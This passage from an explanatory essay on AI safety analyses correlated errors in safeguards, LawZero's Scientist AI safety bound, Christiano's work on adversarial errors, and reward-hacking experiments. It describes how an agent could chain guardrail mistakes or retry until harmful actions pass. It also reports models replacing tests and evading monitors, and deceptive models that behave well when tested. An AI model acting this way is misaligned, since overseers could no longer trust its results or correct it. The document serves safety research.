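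When three helpers serve as safeguards in series, training that rewards a model for satisfying all of them at once favours answers that all three overrate. If these answers start at one in a million and each round of training doubles their odds, they will make up about half of all answers after 20 rounds. With one helper that overrates 1% of answers, this would take about seven rounds, so the two extra helpers delay the problem by only about 13 rounds. The extra helpers are more useful if the shared errors are so rare that training never encounters one.

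### Catastrophes that need many conditions

Some harms require many things to go wrong even if there is only one safeguard. In the earlier example from ARC, a catastrophe happens only if 20 conditions all hold, each with a 1% chance, so its probability is 10<sup>−40</sup> if the conditions are independent.

ARC claims that catastrophic actions are too complex for an AI system to take at random, so a model that takes one with any appreciable probability must sometimes be choosing to. ARC hopes to use this to distinguish a benign model from a deceptive one that behaves well in tests. Its estimates of the probability of catastrophe would not have to be precise, because that probability should be much higher for the deceptive model.

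A rare common cause can ruin the calculation. Suppose that one input in 10,000 puts the model in a state where each of the 20 conditions has a 90% chance of holding. The overall rate of each condition is still about 1%, but the chance of all 20 together is now at least

0.0001 × 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.000012,

or 12 in a million. That is 10<sup>35</sup> times the estimate that assumes independence.

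The common cause could be a decision by the model to do harm, which is what ARC wants to detect, or it could be an ordinary event such as an outage. Suppose an agent does damage only when a message is urgent, comes from an administrator and concerns backups, and each of these is true of one message in 5,000. If they were independent, all three would be true of one message in 125 billion. But urgent messages from administrators about backups may be common during an outage, and studying the model would not reveal how often outages happen.

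ARC recognizes that independence is only a starting point, and that researchers would have to correct the estimate for how training shaped the network.

Conditions that last longer are more likely to coincide. Suppose a harm requires a leaked password and a disabled alarm, and each has a 1% chance of arising on any given day. The chance that both arise on the same day is 0.01%. If each lasts 30 days, the chance that both are present on a given day is about 7%.

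An agent that wants the outcome can exploit this persistence. If it can tell when it has achieved one of ARC's 20 conditions, and can maintain that condition while it works on the next, it needs about 100 attempts for each, or 2,000 in all. Achieving all 20 at once by chance would take about 10<sup>40</sup> attempts. The agent's task is much harder if conditions lapse or a failed attempt alerts someone, but its difficulty then depends on those details rather than on the product of the 20 probabilities.

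### Harms that need one error

Many serious harms can result from a single error. An agent can delete a database with one command, and Yang adds that it can publish a secret credential in a single call. ARC's claim does not cover most such cases, because ARC's example of a catastrophe is the destruction of all life on Earth.

*The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, a nonprofit trying to design AI systems that are safe from the start, contains another possible example. In it, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The system privately estimates a 55% chance that they would, and then a 30% chance that giving this answer would lead to harm, so it withholds the answer. If it had badly underestimated the second probability, that error alone could have led it to give the user what they needed.

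The number of errors a harm requires depends partly on how people set up the system. If an agent can delete a database and all its backups, one bad command may destroy the data permanently. If someone else controls the backups, the same loss takes at least one more error. Giving agents broader permissions can therefore allow a single error to cause a harm that would otherwise require several.

### An argument from coordinated errors

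LawZero has developed a formal safety argument for Scientist AI, the design that Dung and Mai assessed. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that would cause a harm requiring many errors.

Scientist AI is built around a Predictor, which takes a statement and gives the probability that it is true. The training data distinguishes facts, such as measurements, from claims that somebody made, so "the Earth is flat" enters the data only as a record that a source said it. Training moves the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by updating a given set of initial beliefs on this data.

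Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers follow the evidence and are not chosen for their effects, though an honest answer can still be wrong. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor as a guardrail to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a harm the designers specified, compared with giving no answer. If the estimated increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its whole deployment behind this guardrail would still raise the odds of the harm by more than a set limit.

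Their argument begins with the number of errors needed. For a difficult harm, the Predictor must underestimate the risk of many answers in ways that keep the same harmful plan going. In one example, the guardrail watches over a mental-health chatbot that could gradually do severe harm to its users. To let this happen, the guardrail might have to make about 100 errors for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors would make any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 is

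0.01<sup>10,000</sup> = 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence. The real share could be far larger, because the same network makes all 10,000 judgements. If one predictor in a million tends to treat slow influence as harmless, that tendency might produce most of the errors, and the share of dangerous predictors could then be close to one in a million.

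The next claim is that dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss. The loss measures how far a predictor is from the ideal posterior. At a given loss, a predictor can be wrong in many ways, and only a few of them should help a particular harmful plan.

Finally, training must not make the dangerous predictors much more common. Bengio and colleagues require training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it must not reward or select a predictor for what its answers cause. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. If developers chose the version of a predictor whose forecasts proved most accurate after release, they could reward the same behaviour.

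The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its answers. Developers may also record those effects and add them to the data for a later training run, but they may not use them to score or select the current Predictor.

The paper also gives a mathematical version of this rule. If two possible futures are equally likely under the initial beliefs, swapping them should make no difference to training. In one example, a point moves left or right along a line, and the Predictor's forecasts influence which way it goes. A Predictor that obeys the symmetry cannot steer the point to +5 from both sides, because in the mirror image it would steer it to −5. It could still steer the point to zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries exist and whether the harmful outcome breaks them.

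### The two factors in the bound

Bengio and colleagues divide predictors into narrow bands of similar loss. Their main theorem says that, at any step of training,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>.

*R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are still random. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If *R*<sub>shell</sub> is one in a billion and *C*<sub>bad</sub> is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If *C*<sub>bad</sub> is instead a billion, the bound is 1 and gives no information.

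The overall chance of a dangerous Predictor is the average of the bands' dangerous shares, weighted by how likely training is to land in each band. No share exceeds *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>, so the overall chance doesn't either.

This resembles the earlier ratio limit, *q* ≤ *Mp*, with *C*<sub>bad</sub> in place of *M* and *R*<sub>shell</sub> in place of *p*. Using bands matters because training greatly reduces the loss, which makes accurate predictors far more common than they were at the start. *C*<sub>bad</sub> counts only a shift towards danger among predictors of similar accuracy, not this general improvement.

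The paper uses a geometric argument to support a small *R*<sub>shell</sub>. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with very many dimensions, of which a harmful plan involves only a small fraction. Suppose there are a million dimensions and the plan involves 10,000. If all directions are equally likely, those 10,000 dimensions contain 1% of the total squared error on average. By the paper's formula, the chance that they contain at least 2% is at most about 10<sup>−850</sup>.

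In real networks, some directions are more likely than others, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the argument fail. Some changes to a network barely affect its loss, so a band contains many predictors that differ in those ways. If the errors needed for harm lie in the same directions, a typical predictor could already have more than 2% of its error there.

A simple fault could also produce many of the necessary errors. The guardrail compares the estimated odds of harm with and without an answer, so a Predictor that gives the same estimate in both cases will never trigger it, however dangerous the answer. The paper requires training to give significant weight to questions about harm, which should penalize this fault. The paper does not establish how many predictors with this fault, or a milder version of it, remain in each band.

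Researchers also cannot easily measure *R*<sub>shell</sub>. A network with random weights almost never predicts well, so sampling such networks reveals little about the accurate ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.

### What the paper proves and what it argues

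Bengio and colleagues label formal results and informal arguments differently. The table shows the status of the main parts of the safety case.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub> | Proved, if training can multiply the dangerous share in a band only by a limited factor |
| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved from the paper's definitions |
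| Difficult harms need many coordinated errors | A restriction on which harms the argument covers |
| *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small | Argued |
| *C*<sub>bad</sub> is small | Argued |
| The ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |

The theorem would still hold if *C*<sub>bad</sub> were a trillion, so the case for safety depends on the arguments that both factors are small. The more detailed bound proved in the appendix also assumes that dangerous predictors are rare.

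The assumption about the ideal posterior matters because a series of answers could be harmful even if each one passes the guardrail. For example, 1,000 answers might each raise the odds of harm by 0.5%, which is below the threshold for a single answer. If these increases multiply, the odds rise about 150-fold. According to the paper, designers would have to check or assume that this does not happen.

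### Objections and replies

The most direct objection is that training could make dangerous predictors more common by accident, if the danger accompanies something training favours. Suppose the odds of predictors with a dangerous trait grow by 1% at each update, relative to others with the same loss. Those odds would grow about 21,000-fold after 1,000 updates and about nine trillion-fold after 3,000, enough to make these predictors the vast majority even if they started as one in a billion.

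Bengio and colleagues accept that such accidents are possible, and *C*<sub>bad</sub> is meant to account for them. They expect it to be small because training has no information about which predictors are dangerous. They also propose testing whether anything that affects training, such as the size of the gradients, can distinguish dangerous predictors from others with the same loss. Their reply is convincing for a harm that needs a very specific plan, but weaker for a broad trait, such as underestimating unfamiliar risks, which could easily be linked to something that training favours.

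Another objection is that the network could develop an inner optimizer, a part that pursues its own goal. The paper argues that the cause of the errors makes no difference, because an inner optimizer would still have to produce the coordinated errors, and predictors that produce them are rare.

But an inner optimizer could be a common cause of the errors, with a single goal coordinating 10,000 of them. How rarely the errors occur separately is then a poor guide to how rarely a network makes all of them. The loss may not reveal such a network either, because it averages over all the training questions. If training covers 10 billion equally weighted questions, 10,000 wrong answers affect only one in a million.

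A third worry is that the Predictor might encode information that its answers do not express. The design includes an Explainer, which proposes statements that could account for the evidence. The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, and these probabilities contribute to the final answer. A misleading explanation should therefore conflict with other probabilities and raise the loss.

Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem, because a network might contain knowledge that can't be put into words. For that case they again rely on coordinated errors being rare, so their answer is no stronger than the one they give for the inner optimizer.

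### What the argument leaves out

The paper does not cover uncoordinated honest mistakes, such as those caused by too little data or computation, so it leaves out many of the harms that need only one error. It also does not cover deliberate misuse, attacks through specially written queries, or deployments where several Predictors interact. It does not establish that the ideal posterior would recognize every important danger, or that the designers have specified the right harm.

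The design is incomplete. The paper states what the system for labelling facts and claims must achieve but does not supply a finished method. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than conventional models for the foreseeable future, which would discourage companies from using it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This claim applies within the design and does not mean that the design will match its competitors.

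LawZero also presents Scientist AI as an ideal guardrail for other AI systems, but the argument does not show that an agent with this guardrail is safe. The Predictor's honest mistakes may be scattered and serve no plan of its own, but the agent can use them in its plan. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000, and a catastrophe needs 20 such actions. If the mistakes are independent, 20 harmful actions chosen at random all pass with a probability of 10<sup>−80</sup>. An agent that can keep trying until each action passes needs about 200,000 attempts in total, and far fewer if the same mistake lets all 20 pass.

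## Correcting errors after they have been used

An agent that finds one reusable mistake in a guardrail can keep using it until someone corrects it. Suppose the checker that misreads tables handles a million outputs a day and by chance passes about one harmful output. A user then discovers the flaw and starts using it to get 1,000 harmful outputs an hour past the checker. If the developers fix the checker after 24 hours, 24,000 of these outputs will have got through, compared with 1,000 if they fix it after one hour. The checker's chance error rate of one in a million affects neither figure. The damage depends on how soon someone notices the error, how quickly they can correct it, and whether the correction also covers similar errors.

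### A few mistakes, at any time

In *Handling adversarial errors* (2016), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked what designers can assume about a system that is still learning. Training data never covers everything, so the system will make some mistakes after release. For many learning methods, though, researchers can prove a limit on the total number of mistakes.

Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 possible rules for answering a series of yes-or-no questions, and one of them is always right. A learner gives whichever answer most of the remaining rules support, then discards every rule that was wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner can make at most nine mistakes, however many questions it faces. But a mistake can come at any time, including when the answer matters most, because two rules might agree on every question for ten years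 before they differ.

Christiano saw three possible responses. Designers could give up supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers), understand it well enough to control when errors occur, or build systems that survive a few errors even at the worst moments. He preferred the last, because supervised learning works very well and he doubted that anyone could control the timing of its errors.

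To test a design, he assumed that errors would occur at the worst moments, and he called such errors "adversarial". Ordinary ignorance could cause them, without anything favouring the error. If a design failed under this assumption, he took that as a sign that its training data might be missing something important.

### One wrong belief about a prime

Christiano's example is a method he had proposed for training an AI on questions too big for a person to check. A trainer asks whether the number of primes from 1 to 8,000 is even or odd. To score the answer, the trainer asks the same question about 1 to 4,000 and about 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the original answer if it is consistent with the other two. The trainer then picks one of the halves at random and checks that answer in the same way. After about 13 halvings, the remaining claim is about a single number, and a person can check it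 by hand.

If the AI makes no mistake at any step, all its answers must be right. But it can be rewarded for a wrong answer if it has just one false belief, that 1 is prime. There are 550 primes up to 4,000 and 457 from there to 8,000, so the total is 1,007, which is odd. The AI counts 551 in the first half, so it answers "odd" for each half and "even" for the whole range. These answers are consistent, so the trainer rewards the wrong one. Later checks are consistent too, and the trainer discovers the false belief only if every random choice leads towards the number 1, which has a chance of about one in 8,000.

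The AI is right about 7,999 of the 8,000 numbers, but it always gets the original question wrong. If the trainer repeats the whole process 1,000 times, there is still an 88% chance that nobody has found the mistake. On average, the AI gives about 8,000 wrong answers for each correction.

Christiano concluded that designers need a way to direct attention to the cases most likely to hold a surprise. In a follow-up, *Handling errors with arguments*, he proposed having AIs compete to help a human overseer. In the prime-number example, a rival AI that knew 1 was not prime could lead the trainer to the mistake in about 13 steps by choosing the disputed half at each step, but a rival with the same false belief could not help.

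### What one correction costs

A limit on mistakes covers only the mistakes the learner gets feedback on. If people review a random 1% of the learner's decisions, it will make 99 bad decisions on average before the one they catch. It therefore makes about 100 bad decisions for each correction, or about 1,000 for ten corrections.

Reviewers may also fail to recognize a bad decision, and the learner may need several examples before it changes. If they review a share *r* of decisions and recognize a bad one with probability *d*, and the learner needs *m* corrected examples, the expected number of bad decisions is

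*m* / (*rd*).

With *r* at 1%, *d* at 50% and *m* at 10, this comes to 2,000. Any bad decisions the learner makes before retraining add to the total. At 50 a day, a week's delay adds 350.

These are averages, and the first correction may take much longer. Even if reviewers recognize every bad decision they see, reviewing a random 1% of decisions has a 37% chance of missing the first 100 bad ones and a 5% chance of missing the first 300. Choosing what to review can help far more than reviewing a little more of everything. For example, reviewers who already suspect that the errors involve tables could read every table and catch the first harmful one.

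If developers train a model for a month and then release it without further training, it gets no feedback and the limit does not apply. Christiano notes that such a model may keep making the same mistake.

### Errors that wait for the worst moment

Christiano also described two ways in which errors really could come at the worst time, though he called both outlandish.

In the first, aliens breed humans to solve problems, allowing them one child for each challenge they solve. The humans come to love challenges, but they also care about other things. If they learned what their answers were for, they might give a wrong one on purpose to escape. Training similarly keeps the models that perform well. A model can survive by doing the task reliably, or by caring about its own survival and recognizing that this requires performing well. The second kind of model may behave differently once its survival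 no longer depends on performance.

In the other case, a learner weighs hypotheses by how well they have predicted its observations. Some false hypotheses make the same predictions as the truth in almost every case, so evidence rarely counts against them. For example, a learner might suspect that its world is a computer simulation that will soon end. It could then act very strangely just before it expects the simulation to end.

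Christiano replied that continued feedback limits how often either can happen. If the simulation does not end, the learner becomes less confident that it is in one. Suppose it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the simulation is about to end, and each failed prediction cuts those odds tenfold. After three failures the odds are even, and after five they are 100 to 1 against. Similarly, if developers keep selecting models by their behaviour in real use, selection will increasingly favour honest models over those that misbehave when the stakes rise.

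He accepted that this could fail if the search got stuck without ever finding an honest model, or if the learner was almost certain that it was in a simulation. He treated these as failures of the learning algorithm, to be solved separately. His reply also limits only the number of strange acts, not the harm from each. Nine bad translations may be tolerable, but one act that disables the feedback could remove the limit.

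### Is weak robustness only slow learning?

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warned that a main system might exploit the helper systems that train it. In the discussion under it, readers disputed how much continued correction can achieve. One critic argued that vulnerable helpers only make training slower. In the critic's account, when a language model learns to exploit a reward model, the exploits appear among the answers that people rate. Those ratings correct the reward model, and training continues. The reward model therefore needs to be accurate only on the language model's current answers, and only until the next round of ratings. The critic added that larger models seemed to need fewer ratings, and that companies had commercial reasons to reduce the number further.

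One of the post's authors largely agreed about ordinary training from human ratings. At worst, the language model would keep moving from one exploit to another, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. But the author thought the number of ratings needed could still be a serious obstacle. Suppose 20 stylistic tricks can fool a reward model, alone or in any combination. Correcting them all takes 20 corrections if each removes one trick wherever it appears, but more than a million if each removes only the exact combination that people saw.

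The author also doubted that people could correct answers too complex for them to judge. The critic had accepted that people must not be fooled themselves, but considered this a separate problem.

They also disagreed about the lasting effects of an exploit. The author worried that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly might strengthen a part of the language model that works against its developers. Later corrections might remove that part, or they might train it to hide better. The critic expected that briefly exploiting a reward model would have little effect on the language model's behaviour elsewhere. As one remedy, the author suggested returning to an earlier saved version of the language model whenever people correct the reward model, so that the language model never keeps what it learned from the exploit. This would slow training.

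For the critic to be right, three things must hold:

- People notice the error.
- They can undo its harm, or the harm is small enough to accept.
- The correction covers other errors of the same kind, or there are few enough to correct one at a time.

### Harm that people cannot undo

In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano later set out the case where harm is not a problem. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. This requires that the AI cannot seize resources or corrupt its own training before retraining changes its behaviour. Developers can then train it on situations as they arise, without having to foresee them.

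Let *ρ* be the most harm that a single decision can do, *k* the number of decisions that pass before developers can retrain on the results, and *T* the total number of decisions. His goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned model, to grow no faster than

*ρk*√*T*.

If *T* becomes four times as large, this limit only doubles, so the limit on the average loss per decision halves. But *ρk*, the damage that the AI can do before retraining, has to be small compared with everything at stake. If each decision can cost at most $10 and 10,000 decisions pass before retraining, *ρk* is $100,000. If one decision can destroy a company, retraining the AI will not save the company. Christiano notes that the standard proof of such a limit covers only simpler learning problems, and gives an informal argument for neural networks.

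Low stakes do not guarantee safety either. Christiano imagines a world where every big change has to happen in thousands of small steps. An AI could still do enormous damage there if people did not understand where the steps led.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any error. They illustrate the problem with a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner with no other information can't tell which is which, and trying one to find out commits it permanently to that action's outcome.

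The 2025 paper lets the learner ask a mentor what to do. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) had proved that in general a learner must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting could be learned in a setting without catastrophes, the learner can ask less and less often over time and still keep the risk close to the mentor's. The 2025 paper extends this result to a learner that must also earn high reward.

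The guarantee is weak when situations are complicated. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, the limit on how far the learner's total reward falls short of the mentor's grows with the number of steps *T* as

*T*<sup>(2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)</sup>.

With ten numbers, halving the average shortfall that this limit allows takes 2<sup>22</sup>, or about four million, times as many steps.

The method also relies on the learner asking for help when a situation is unlike anything it has seen. This could prevent many incidental errors, but an exploit may look familiar, as a harmful table looks much like any other table. An agent with its own aim may also choose not to ask. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human during the attack on Hugging Face.

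### Correcting only the errors that people notice

If developers penalize only the exploits they can detect, training can favour undetected ones. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, using the environment from *Countdown-Code*. A model has to combine a list of numbers to reach a target, and it returns both a solution and the test that checks it. It can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule about using each number once, or substituting an easier problem. Their monitor caught every replaced test but no other kind of cheating.

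Before reinforcement learning, the model, a version of Qwen3-8B, removed the rule in 1.6% of attempts. With no penalty, it learned to replace the test in most attempts. When the researchers penalized everything the monitor flagged, the model stopped replacing tests but removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. The monitor missed these removals, so a developer relying on it would have measured a cheating rate of zero. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

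Penalties work better when the detector has no blind spot. In the original *Countdown-Code* experiments, cheating always required changing a file, so a simple file comparison could catch it. Penalties kept cheating below 20%, and the model's honest performance continued to improve.

Ward and colleagues propose a method that gives the model no extra reward for evading the monitor. They add two small sets of weights to the model before training. When the monitor flags an attempt, the model still receives the reward, but training on that attempt updates only one of the two sets. The researchers delete that set after training. In the number game, this reduced every kind of cheating almost to zero, including the kinds that the monitor could not detect. Those kinds had never become common during training, probably because the model already got full reward by replacing the test, so another exploit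 would have added little.

The experiments show that penalties can lead a model to cheat in ways its monitor can't detect. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately chose environments where it would. The monitors also followed simple rules, and a language model acting as monitor might have less predictable blind spots.

### Whether a repair covers the next exploit

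Even when developers notice an exploit, fixing it may leave others. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a language model to write a counsellor's replies to patients, using a reward model that predicted which replies psychologists would prefer. During training, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. The reward kept rising, but the score on a separate counselling benchmark rose and then fell.

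The researchers collected a list of such exploits and used it to build about 15,000 pairs of replies. Each pair contained two replies to the same prompt, a highly rated one with none of the listed exploits and a worse one with at least one of them. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model. When they trained a language model against it, the reward again kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell. The exploits this time were mostly different from those found with the original reward model.

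The reward models before and after the repair were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, at 78.48% and 78.61% respectively. Accuracy on these pairs therefore did not indicate which exploits the repair had removed or how many remained.

Correcting exploits as they appeared worked better. Every five training steps, another language model read 32 replies and could propose a penalty for an exploit that the reward model seemed to favour. A judge then checked every new reply against the current list. Over the last quarter of training, the benchmark score averaged 3.84, compared with 3.39 without penalties. The model that proposed the penalties also scored the benchmark, which might have favoured this method, but a different judge gave a similar result.

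This partly supports the critic of FAR.AI's post, since frequent correction let training continue longer with better results. But the list of penalties tended to grow. Less common exploits disappeared within a few steps, while the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end.

Developers can also search for exploits before training begins. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes training one model to find poor answers that a reward model overrates, then adding those answers to the reward model's training data. This made reward models harder to exploit and later training more stable. Ziegler and colleagues similarly retrained their injury filter, after which people took longer to beat it but still could.

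Some repairs also work on cases that people did not correct. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to exploit a reward model and another, the auditor, to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activity. An auditor trained on one kind of task helped suppress exploits on others. The tendency to exploit also spread, as a model trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic without being directly rewarded for it.

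Ward and colleagues found a broad effect in a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They trained it on examples of coding work, half of which contained cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating examples. After they deleted the set of weights that had learned from the labelled examples, the model did not cheat on any of 99 new tasks, even when the prompt told it to. Before this training, the model cheated on about 30% of them with the same prompt. However, they chose the labelled examples at random, so these probably included most kinds of cheating, whereas a monitor with a blind spot would leave some kinds entirely unlabelled.

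The experiments by Baldo, Ward and their colleagues do not show whether a repair removes a model's aim of pleasing its grader, if the model has one. Developers could investigate this by running Højmark and colleagues' test for reward-seeking before and after a repair.
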